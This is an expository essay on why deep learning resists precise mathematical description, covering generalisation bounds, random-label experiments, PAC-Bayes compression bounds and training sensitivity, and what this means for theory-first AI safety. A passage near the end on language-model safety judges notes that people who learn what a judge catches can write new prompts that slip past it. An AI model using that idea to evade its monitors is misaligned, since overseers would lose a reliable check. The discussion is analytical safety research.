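# Why deep learning resists precise mathematical description, and what follows for theory-first AI safety

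## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Engineers build a large network of simple arithmetic units and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers inside it until the network does some task well. AI safety research tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is theory-first, meaning that it starts from formal definitions and theorems about agents or learners in general and applies them to actual systems afterwards. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, and his co-author Thomas Woodside complained that theory-first work had made little progress because deep learning "resists the precise and universal mathematical characterizations preferred by some safety approaches".

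They criticized an older body of work, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, on the risks of systems that nobody had yet built. They called many of these approaches pre-paradigmatic, meaning roughly that the researchers shared no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. They also complained that safety teams at AI companies ran experiments on real networks that often doubled as work on making the networks more capable. They proposed borrowing the habits of ordinary machine learning research, such as metrics and simplified test problems, and said explicitly that this should complement the existing approaches, not replace them.

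The evidence they gave was mostly historical. In the 1980s researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and optimisation. Many able people spent years on this before networks trained on large collections of images outperformed their methods. Woodside told a reader that mathematical proof had done little to make networks more capable, so it would probably do little to make them safe, although a usable theory would give stronger assurance than trial and error if anyone could produce one. The reader answered that theory had shaped machine learning for decades before deep learning performed better, and that people had used theory alone to predict failures that later appeared in real systems.

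The story of computer vision is about using mathematics to build a system that recognises objects. Whether mathematics can describe the system that worked best is a separate question, and judging it requires some knowledge of what a neural network is.

### Networks, weights and training

Suppose someone wants a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. Each photograph is a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots, so the program receives 4,096 brightness values and should return the probability that the animal is a cat. Writing this program by hand is close to hopeless. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) remark in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people invented deep learning because of this difficulty.

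A neural network gets around it with a flexible formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a small network for this task, a hundred units each multiply every brightness value by a separate weight and add up the results. Each unit outputs its total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. A final unit uses another hundred weights to combine these outputs into one number between 0 and 1. The network has about 410,000 weights in all. Large modern systems have hundreds of billions, in many layers, but the ingredients are similar.

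The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than chance. Improving them requires a measure of how wrong they are, called the loss function. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The average loss over all the training photographs is written $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

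Gradient descent then lowers that number step by step:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The rule moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For one weight $w$ with the loss $(w-3)^2$, the slope at $w=0$ is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps approach 3, where the loss is zero. The same rule applies to 410,000 weights, but the loss is then a surface in 410,000 dimensions and may have dips and flat stretches where descent stalls.

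Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, which is more than scientists in most fields can do with the things they study. In their view, the obstacle is complexity, because the parts are simple and visible but their combined behavior is hard to predict.

### Generalisation and distribution shift

The user cares about generalisation, meaning how well the trained network performs on inputs it was not trained on. A low loss on the training photographs does not guarantee good generalisation, since a program could achieve it by memorising them. The usual check is to hold back some photographs during training and count the network's errors on those.

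This check is informative only about new photographs from the same source as the old ones, with the same mix of breeds, lighting and cameras. If the training photographs show cats on sofas and dogs on lawns, the network may have learned to recognize the furniture instead of the animals. The held-back photographs will not reveal this because they have the same sofas, but a photograph of a cat on a lawn will. A change between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives later is called a distribution shift. Dietterich (2025) pointed out in a talk on safety engineering that the statistical guarantees of learning theory cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

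Even a small shift can matter. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an experiment in which a drone that had learned to race by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions easily outperformed the learned controllers.

### Taking the claim apart

"Precise and universal mathematical characterizations" packs several things together, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others.

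A "precise" description of deep learning could mean exact theorems about networks, or it could mean something like a physical law, which is often only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores individual molecules and holds exactly only in a limit that no real gas reaches, yet it is extremely useful. The theorist Mikhail Belkin wants a theory of deep learning that is precise in this second sense. In a passage quoted in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023), he describes the task as "identifying precise measurable quantities and mathematically describing their patterns", as physicists and engineers do, and distinguishes it from proving rigorous theorems. Such a theory could be possible even if deep learning resists exact theorems.

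The claim is strongest about universal characterisations, in the strict sense of mathematical statements that hold for every system of a broad class, whatever its data or training details. Proofs show that this is too strict a standard for learning. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data. If a coin toss had decided the label of every photograph, for example, ten thousand labelled photographs would carry no information about the next label. So the classifier must work partly because of regularities in real cats and dogs.

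A sharper case is the parity function. The input is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. A modest network can represent this function perfectly, but gradient descent cannot find it efficiently. A guess that gets the subset wrong by a single position is right exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to improve the guess. With 30 positions, there are already more than a billion possible subsets.

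Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that any explanation of deep learning's success that works for arbitrary targets is insufficient, because it would also predict success on parity, where deep learning fails. Their own theorem has this limitation. They studied tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can also represent parity, and proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the loss has no false bottoms for any target the network can represent. This holds for both easy and hopeless targets, so the theorem cannot distinguish between them. They think parity is probably hard to learn because its loss surface has extremely flat regions.

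Worst-case statements are true of every instance in a class, while average-case statements are true on average over a stated distribution of instances. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of labelled examples. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cautions that the theorem shows that some instances are hard, which does not make the instances that arise in practice hard. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training networks in practice.

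Studying the worst case is often a poor way to explain why training works, but the worst case is harder to dismiss when the concern is safety. A classifier that is right on 99.9 per cent of photographs may still fail on one chosen by an adversary, and its average accuracy on ordinary photographs does not measure that risk. People who want a guarantee, a proved statement that a property holds under stated assumptions, are usually concerned with such cases.

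Finally, a theory may be about training or about the finished network. Simon and colleagues propose a physics-like theory of training called learning mechanics, which would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, and check the predictions by experiment. *Quick paper review*, a response to their paper from April 2026, objects that this offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. That is a fair description of the theory's scope. One could know exactly how fast the classifier's error will fall during training without knowing whether the classifier relies on the animal or the sofa.

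### Four kinds of knowledge about a network

People who say deep learning theory has failed and people who say it is doing well often have different kinds of result in mind. For this reason, Zhao's (2026) monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* marks the status of each statement, separating theorems from proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes. A slightly different list is more useful for the argument about safety.

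1. A **theorem** follows from its assumptions with certainty. Change the cat-and-dog network so that its units pass on every total, negative ones included, and use squared error as the loss. The result is a linear network. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that for two-layer networks of this kind every local minimum of the loss is a global one, so descent cannot get stuck in a second-rate valley. Unfortunately a linear network can compute only linear functions of the brightness values, which is not enough to tell cats from dogs with any reliability.

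2. An **average-case calculation** predicts what happens typically, given some statistics of the data. If one replaces a network by its straight-line approximation around the starting weights, one can calculate the error it will make on new inputs, on average over random draws of the training set. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions match experiments well. The approximation is good when the weights barely move during training. Networks that develop new internal features do better than that, and for them the calculation often overestimates how many examples they need.

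3. An **empirical law** is a regularity that researchers measured first and may or may not explain later. The best known are the scaling laws: within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. If the exponent were 0.1, say, ten times the data would cut the loss by about a fifth, and another tenfold increase would cut it by a fifth again. Nobody can yet derive the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

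4. A **test result** is a measurement of particular systems on particular inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, deep learning brought the error rate down from 26 per cent to less than 3 per cent, according to the National Academies. That is a fact about those networks and those photographs, and the drones on their altered track are a reminder of how far such facts travel.

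Items further down the list offer less certainty but are closer to real systems. The pattern is only rough, since someone can also try to prove a theorem about one specific finished network, but it explains much of the frustration on both sides. Hendrycks and Woodside made an exception for the third kind, because they regarded the steady improvement of larger models as more robust than any available theory.

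### "Not yet" and "never"

The 2022 claim also varies in strength. In some places Hendrycks and Woodside described the state of the field, writing that progress in deep learning was "currently" not well formulated as an applied mathematics problem, and that theory had not "(yet)" produced insights anyone could act on. Elsewhere they denied that computer vision is an applied mathematics problem at all, which sounds like a claim about what is possible.

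The weaker version can be judged from the record alone, and the optimists largely concede it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework explains why networks work, and that theory has little role in everyday practice. They answer the charge that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, that far more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is reasonable, but researchers in a field that was making no progress could argue the same. *Quick paper review* estimated that all but three or four groups in the independent safety community had long since given up on such a theory. A few days later, in a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same reviewer said that further reading had made them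 slightly more positive.

The stronger version needs an argument that no theory could succeed. The impossibility results show this only for theories that cover arbitrary data, so a theory that makes assumptions about a particular kind of data, such as photographs of animals or human language, might still succeed. In the *Conclusion* of his later textbook's chapter on complex systems, Hendrycks argues that AI safety is not a mathematical puzzle that people can solve once and for all, because it requires continuing effort as circumstances change. This is a different claim, and it could be true even if the theory of networks were complete.

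The two sides' positions on universality are closer than their slogans. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture everywhere else. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a science of learning. It is worse for anyone who needs a guarantee about a single powerful system, because that system may fail in one of the special cases.

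## Why classical learning theory does not explain how networks generalise

Long before deep learning worked, statistical learning theory had theorems about generalisation that hold for any source of data and any method of training. Hendrycks and Woodside thought deep learning resists this kind of universal statement. The theorems apply to neural networks too, but the bounds they give for real networks are mostly useless, and it took theorists years to find versions that give better ones.

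### The simplest bound

Suppose someone writes down a single cat-and-dog classifier before looking at any photographs, and then tries it on $n$ photographs drawn independently from one source. Call the fraction it gets wrong $\hat R$, and let $R$ be the fraction it would get wrong over everything the source could produce. By luck, the sample may make the classifier look better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely that is:

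$$P(R \ge \hat R + t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

This argument does not hold for a trained classifier, because training uses the photographs to select a classifier that does well on them. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that someone gets all ten right by luck, so a perfect score would not show that this person can predict coin tosses.

The fix is to make the inequality hold for every classifier that training might have picked. Let $H$ be the set of candidates and $|H|$ their number. The probability that at least one candidate looks better than it is by $t$ or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

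$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, it grows slowly as candidates are added. With a thousand candidates and 10,000 photographs, the gap between training error and true error is at most 2.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises this limit to 2.9 points.

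A network with 1.6 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, uses 51.2 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 51.2 million possible networks, and $\ln|H|$ is about 35.5 million. If the network is trained on 50,000 images, $2n$ is 100,000. Dividing $\ln|H|$ by $2n$ gives 355, and the square root of that is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out no possible error rate. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Bringing it below 1 would take about 18 million images, and lowering it to 10 percentage points would take 1.8 billion.

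The ordinary check with held-back data gives a much tighter bound. After training there is only one candidate, so $\ln|H|$ is zero. With 10,000 fresh images, and allowing for errors in both directions (which changes $1/\delta$ to $2/\delta$), the measured error is within about 1.4 points of the true one at 95 per cent confidence.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a held-out test gives a sharp estimate of how well a network generalises but does not explain it, so there is still reason to want a theorem. The estimate depends on every detail of one set of weights and one source of data, and it does not show what would happen if the network were deeper or the training set smaller.

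### Networks that memorise noise

Counting bit patterns is a crude way to measure the capacity of a class of models, since many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. Classical theory has subtler measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is roughly how well the best model in the class can match labels chosen by coin flips. If either is small compared with the number of examples, good performance in training carries over to new inputs.

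Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured this ability more or less directly. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images with both the true and the random labels. On test images it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random labels, about what guessing would achieve. A larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of a million random labels across a thousand categories. The networks also fitted labels attached to pure visual noise, and random labels lengthened training by only a small factor.

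The two Inception runs used the same architecture, images and training procedure, but different labels. Any bound based only on what the runs shared must be the same for both. The gap between training and test error was about 90 points in the run with random labels, so the bound must be at least that large. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the full class of networks. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the outcome of training, because its definition does not depend on the labels.

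Most of the Inception network's ability to generalise did not depend on regularisation (training techniques that discourage complicated solutions), although many people would have credited it. When Zhang and colleagues switched these techniques off, the network's test accuracy on true labels dropped only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we cannot resolve the puzzle by assuming that training in practice only reaches a small, simple subset of the networks the architecture allows. If it did, networks trained on random labels would have high training error, and they do not. The particular network that training finds with the true labels may still be simple.

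### Bounds that move the wrong way

After 2016 many theorists tried to prove bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces. They replaced the number of weights with quantities such as how far the weights had moved from their random starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks to read handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times the data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8.

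The bounds were better when each update averaged over a larger batch of examples, so they do not always fail this way. Still, if more data improves the network but makes the bound worse, the bound omits something important.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the strategy used in the derivation above, which is to show that measured error and true error are close for a whole set of models at once. Their main counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates and very many coordinates of random noise. Training amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1.

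With their choice of scale, the informative coordinates in any input contribute 4 points towards the correct answer. For a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the classifier has stored a copy of that example's noise. The noise in a fresh input is almost unrelated to anything stored. When there are a thousand times as many noise coordinates as training examples, it typically contributes about 1 point in either direction. That is rarely enough to outweigh the 4 points from the informative coordinates, so the classifier is nearly always right.

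If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the new data set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. But the score for each example is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

Nearly every training set has an equally probable twin like this, on which the resulting classifier fails completely. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so it cannot exclude all the twins. The bound must therefore be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this holds even when the bound covers only the classifiers that training would produce, all of which have a tiny true error.

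They found the same effect in a neural network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the error but make the bound useless. The proof covers only their constructed cases, and they acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

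### Testing the measures against thousands of networks

A vacuous bound could still be useful if the quantity inside it is larger for networks that generalise badly and only the constants are wrong. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such quantities. They varied seven training settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values each, giving 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, so that no quantity could succeed just by reflecting how well the networks fitted the training data.

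They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by actual generalisation gap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means the order is reversed. The second column below averages over comparisons in which only one setting varies, to guard against measures that merely detect one influential setting. For example, a measure that used only a network's depth would score 0.36 in the first column and 0.11 in the second.

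| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (how strongly each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm (combined strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap with some random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound is a sound theorem, but it tends to favour the wrong network when used to predict which of two will generalise better. Taking more weights to mean worse generalisation is also misleading, since bigger networks tended to generalise slightly better. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights worsen the network's performance on the training data, was the best predictor.

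Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good average can hide cases where a measure is reliably wrong. They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one setting, and scored each measure by its worst case. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it ranked the two networks wrongly every time. Most measures did well when the size of the training set changed, but failed in many more cases when depth changed. Changes in width left little to predict, since only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings remained after the researchers removed differences small enough to be chance.

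This is a harsh standard, and a measure could fail it while being right nine times out of ten. A measure's average performance is probably more informative for everyday engineering. But a universal characterisation of generalisation would have to meet the harsh standard, and in 2020 no measure met it.

### Paying only for the network that training found

The derivation of the simplest bound has a wasteful step. It divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among all possible networks, although hardly any of them will ever come out of training. Suppose the analyst instead gives each network $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allots it a share $P(h)\delta$ of the failure probability. The same algebra then gives

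$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Equal weights, $P(h) = 1/|H|$, give the old bound. The analyst may choose any weights that do not depend on the training data. A poor choice makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

One good choice of $P$ favours networks with short descriptions. If a compression scheme fixed in advance stores the network in $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The recipe in Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula. With 50,000 images, a file of 1,400 bits (175 bytes) gives a gap of about 10 points. That file is about 1/36,000 the size of the original weights.

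This bound can distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories must encode those labels, which takes at least about 166,000 bits on average. Putting that into the formula gives a gap above 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing that applies to new images. A network trained on true labels can be much more compressible, because those labels follow a pattern.

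PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from David McAllester's work in 1999, extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks. The penalty then depends on how much this distribution differs from the one chosen in advance. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be described less exactly, in fewer bits.

The claim that every generalisation bound for a realistic network is vacuous is out of date. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues wrote that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for current tasks, but there were already exceptions. Wilson recounts that in 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an informative bound for networks classifying handwritten digits, and that the same calculation gave a vacuous bound when the labels were noisy. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved that, with at least 95 per cent confidence, a network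 with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Later bounds cover language models with billions of weights.

These results slightly complicate the 2022 claim. The theorem is universal in that it holds for any training method and assumes only that the data are drawn independently from one source. But it gives a useful number only after someone has trained a particular network and measured how far it compresses.

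### Wilson's case that there is little mystery

Wilson uses these bounds as part of his argument that several famous puzzles of deep learning are neither new nor special to neural networks. One is benign overfitting, in which a model that can fit pure noise perfectly still generalises well when the data have structure. Another is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

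Wilson's explanation is what he calls a soft inductive bias. He would allow every solution and favour the simple ones, whereas textbooks often advise restricting a model so that it cannot fit noise. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. When the data lie near a straight line, the fit uses the low powers and is nearly straight, but when the data are noise, it also uses the high powers and passes through every point. The polynomial thus reproduces the random-label result without a neural network. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, can fit CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels and still do reasonably well on test images, and that a linear model can show double descent.

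*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, a 2025 overview of the information-theoretic approach, accepts this argument and cites the non-vacuous bounds as evidence. The argument is a convincing reply to the claim that deep learning invalidated the theory of generalisation, though Wilson adds that deep learning is not fully understood.

The polynomial fit favours simple curves because someone added a penalty for complexity. Nobody wrote such a preference into a large neural network, so it has to come from some combination of the architecture, the training and the data. Larger networks are often more compressible after training than smaller ones. In some experiments, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and even these networks generalised competitively, which suggests that simple solutions take up most of the available space. But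 Wilson says it is still an open question why larger models have a stronger preference for simplicity. The bound shows that a compressible network with low training error will generalise, but doesn't explain why training produces such a network.

Researchers also disagree about which network the bounds describe. In the noisy linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with an excellent bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that nobody can extend that bound to the original classifier. They showed that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original are also nearly vacuous, and they suspect that the successful bounds at the time worked by removing similar noise weights. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest bounds for billion-weight language models do not depend on compressing the weights into a smaller space. An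 engineer who wants a guarantee can avoid the issue by deploying the compressed network, but that does not explain why the original works.

### Where the bounds stand in 2025 and 2026

According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best generalisation bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that many standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of large language models remain vacuous.

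The most impressive recent bounds cover a small change to an existing model. The analyst treats the base model as fixed in advance, so the compressed file needs to contain only the update, not the model's billions of weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a teacher model without limiting its file size. They then trained a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, sometimes only one, and rounded those numbers to save more bits. The bound is still valid because it depends on the size of the final update, not on how the update was found.

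The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy within 6 to 11 per cent of what the students achieved, and 9 to 51 per cent above that of the base models.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply the theory still more directly to safety in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, which studies language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. On one judge with 32 layers, they could store a whole adaptation as one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits. But each layer also needed a 16-bit scale to turn its number back into a usable weight, which added 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled examples, the formula given earlier would put the gap at about 14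 points for 576 bits and 6 for 80. The shared scale gave the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of model, data set and error measure tested, and the size of the adaptation mattered more than the size of the base model.

Because the bound takes the base model as given, it does not explain the base model's own abilities, although most of what the system can do comes from there. Lamb and colleagues also require that the base model be independent of the examples used for the guarantee. If those examples had leaked into the base model's original training data, the guarantee would no longer follow.

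### A tight bound on the wrong distribution

Even with better compression, a bound still depends on the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the examples used to derive it. Suppose a bound shows that a classifier is wrong on at most 1 per cent of photographs. If the source changes so that some photographs become ten times as common as before, the error can rise to 10 per cent. If the new source supplies only photographs that the classifier gets wrong, the error is 100 per cent. The bound implies nothing about kinds of photograph that the old source never produced.

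A preference for short descriptions can even favour the wrong model. If every cat in the training photos is on a sofa and every dog is on a lawn, a rule that detects sofas fits the data as well as one that recognises the animals. If the sofa rule takes fewer bits to describe, it gets the better generalisation guarantee.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this problem is general. Far more predictors fit a finite sample than are correct everywhere, so the sample cannot determine which is right, and the preference for simplicity encourages shortcuts. They expect inputs that expose these shortcuts to persist however large models and data sets become. That seems right, though their argument does not establish how common those inputs will be.

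The papers that give the recent bounds state this limit. Zhu and colleagues need a fresh labelled sample to cover a new distribution. The term for compressed size then drops out of their formula, which leaves essentially an ordinary held-out test. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee holds as long as the monitored model, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same. That mix may include hostile prompts, but people who discover what the judge catches will write different ones, and the judge's owners must then collect new labels and recompute the bound. They can do that only after the new prompts start arriving, which is too late if one of the first leads to serious harm.

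## Three sources of the difficulty: training, data and interaction

Generalisation bounds do not explain why training finds networks that compress so well. One might hope to find the reason by inspecting the training process, since all of it can be observed.

But people can know a rule completely and still find its results hard to predict. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the example of the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

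$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

Ten steps lead from 0.51 to about 0.53 but from 0.52 to about 0.996, a difference that is not obvious from a glance at the formula.

Simon and colleagues attribute the lack of a theory of deep learning to training dynamics that are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and to data that no one has been able to describe simply. Hendrycks and Woodside argue more generally that networks are complex systems, which are hard to analyze part by part.

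### Training: every weight depends on the others

The smallest example of the problem has two weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should output 3 when the input is 1. With squared error, the loss is $(w_1w_2-3)^2$, and its slope with respect to $w_1$ is

$$2(w_1w_2-3)\,w_2$$

If both weights are 1, this slope is −4. If $w_2$ is 0.1 and $w_1$ is still 1, the slope is −0.58. The weights are "coupled" in the sense that the right adjustment to one depends on the others. The network is also nonlinear in its weights, since doubling both quadruples the output. The cat-and-dog classifier has about 410,000 weights, and in general each one's slope depends on all the rest.

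Small differences at the start can also decide where training ends. If both weights start at 0.1, training in small steps moves them both towards 1.73, the square root of 3, but if both start at −0.1, it moves them towards −1.73. The final weights are different, but their product is 3 in both cases.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for this sensitivity in real networks. They made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge. Both learned to classify images about equally well, but blending their weights gave a network with a higher loss than either. Reordering the units to line up the two copies did not help, so the copies had probably learned different functions, not the same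 function with its units shuffled.

The sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and halfway through only very large ones mattered. The copies also did not move apart exponentially, as copies in a simple chaotic system would. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start to training reduced the instability but did not remove it.

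Sensitivity is a worse problem for weather forecasters, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly, than for engineers, who can copy a network's weights exactly and rerun the training. Stein and Raidl therefore think that sensitivity does not prevent anyone from having an accurate model of training, since the training program is one. It does limit how well anyone can predict the outcome without running the program. In one experiment they cite, the choice of distribution for the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network trained successfully with starting weights from one distribution and failed completely with weights from another.

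They conclude that choosing the starting weights is often guesswork, which slightly understates what theory offers. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight, the typical size of the total grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Scaling the weights by $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps that size steady as the network gets wider. Simon and colleagues point out that this well-known rule follows easily from the central limit theorem. The rule doesn't predict what any one weight will do, but it prevents a common failure.

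### Data: the part nobody can write down

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why studying the training procedure alone is not enough. Suppose there are only four possible photographs, and a learner has seen the labels of three. The fourth could be a cat or a dog, so any guess is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 16 ways to label the four photographs, every learning rule gets the unseen photograph right exactly half the time. The same argument works for any number of photographs.

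Deep learning is right much more than half the time, so any theory of its success has to assume, at least implicitly, some property that real labels have and most conceivable labellings lack. Nobody can write down the function that separates cats from dogs, which would be the most direct way to state that property. A slight camera movement may change most of the 4,096 brightness values even though the animal stays the same. To write a rule about pointed ears, someone would first have to define an ear in terms of brightness values, and the rule would then have to work for spaniels, shadows and cats seen from behind.

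Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, despite centuries of instruction books. They think recognising objects is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from a principle, so a system that uses them has to store them.

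*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) identifies the dataset as the part of deep learning that is undeniably not compact. The architecture, loss and learning rule can be described in a few pages. But if the weights depend on the data as well, a full account of how a network trained on ImageNet processes images might have to include all of ImageNet.

However, the no-free-lunch theorem only requires a theory to assume something about the data, not to describe them completely. Simon and colleagues list several regularities that might be enough. In many kinds of images and sounds, finer detail is weaker, and its strength falls as a power of its frequency. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common one, and the third roughly a third as often. Images and text also seem to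 be built hierarchically from smaller pieces. These shared patterns partly explain why one learning method succeeds on such different material.

Models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics of this kind. Nobody yet knows in general which statistics matter or whether they change during training. Some researchers say the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. This seems right, and the theory of data looks like the larger gap. For example, to explain why a cat classifier learned to recognise sofas, one needs to know that the cats in its training photographs were sitting on them.

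### Interaction: the complex-systems argument

Hendrycks and Woodside put deep networks in the same category as ecosystems, financial markets and brains. Such systems have very many interacting parts, and the whole behaves in ways that no part does alone. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that these systems are too organised for statistics, because their parts depend on one another and much of statistics assumes independence. They argue that the systems are also too connected to be understood by studying each part separately and then combining the results. They conclude that reductionism is not enough, and that safety researchers should look for factors that have made other complex systems safer, such as a good safety culture.

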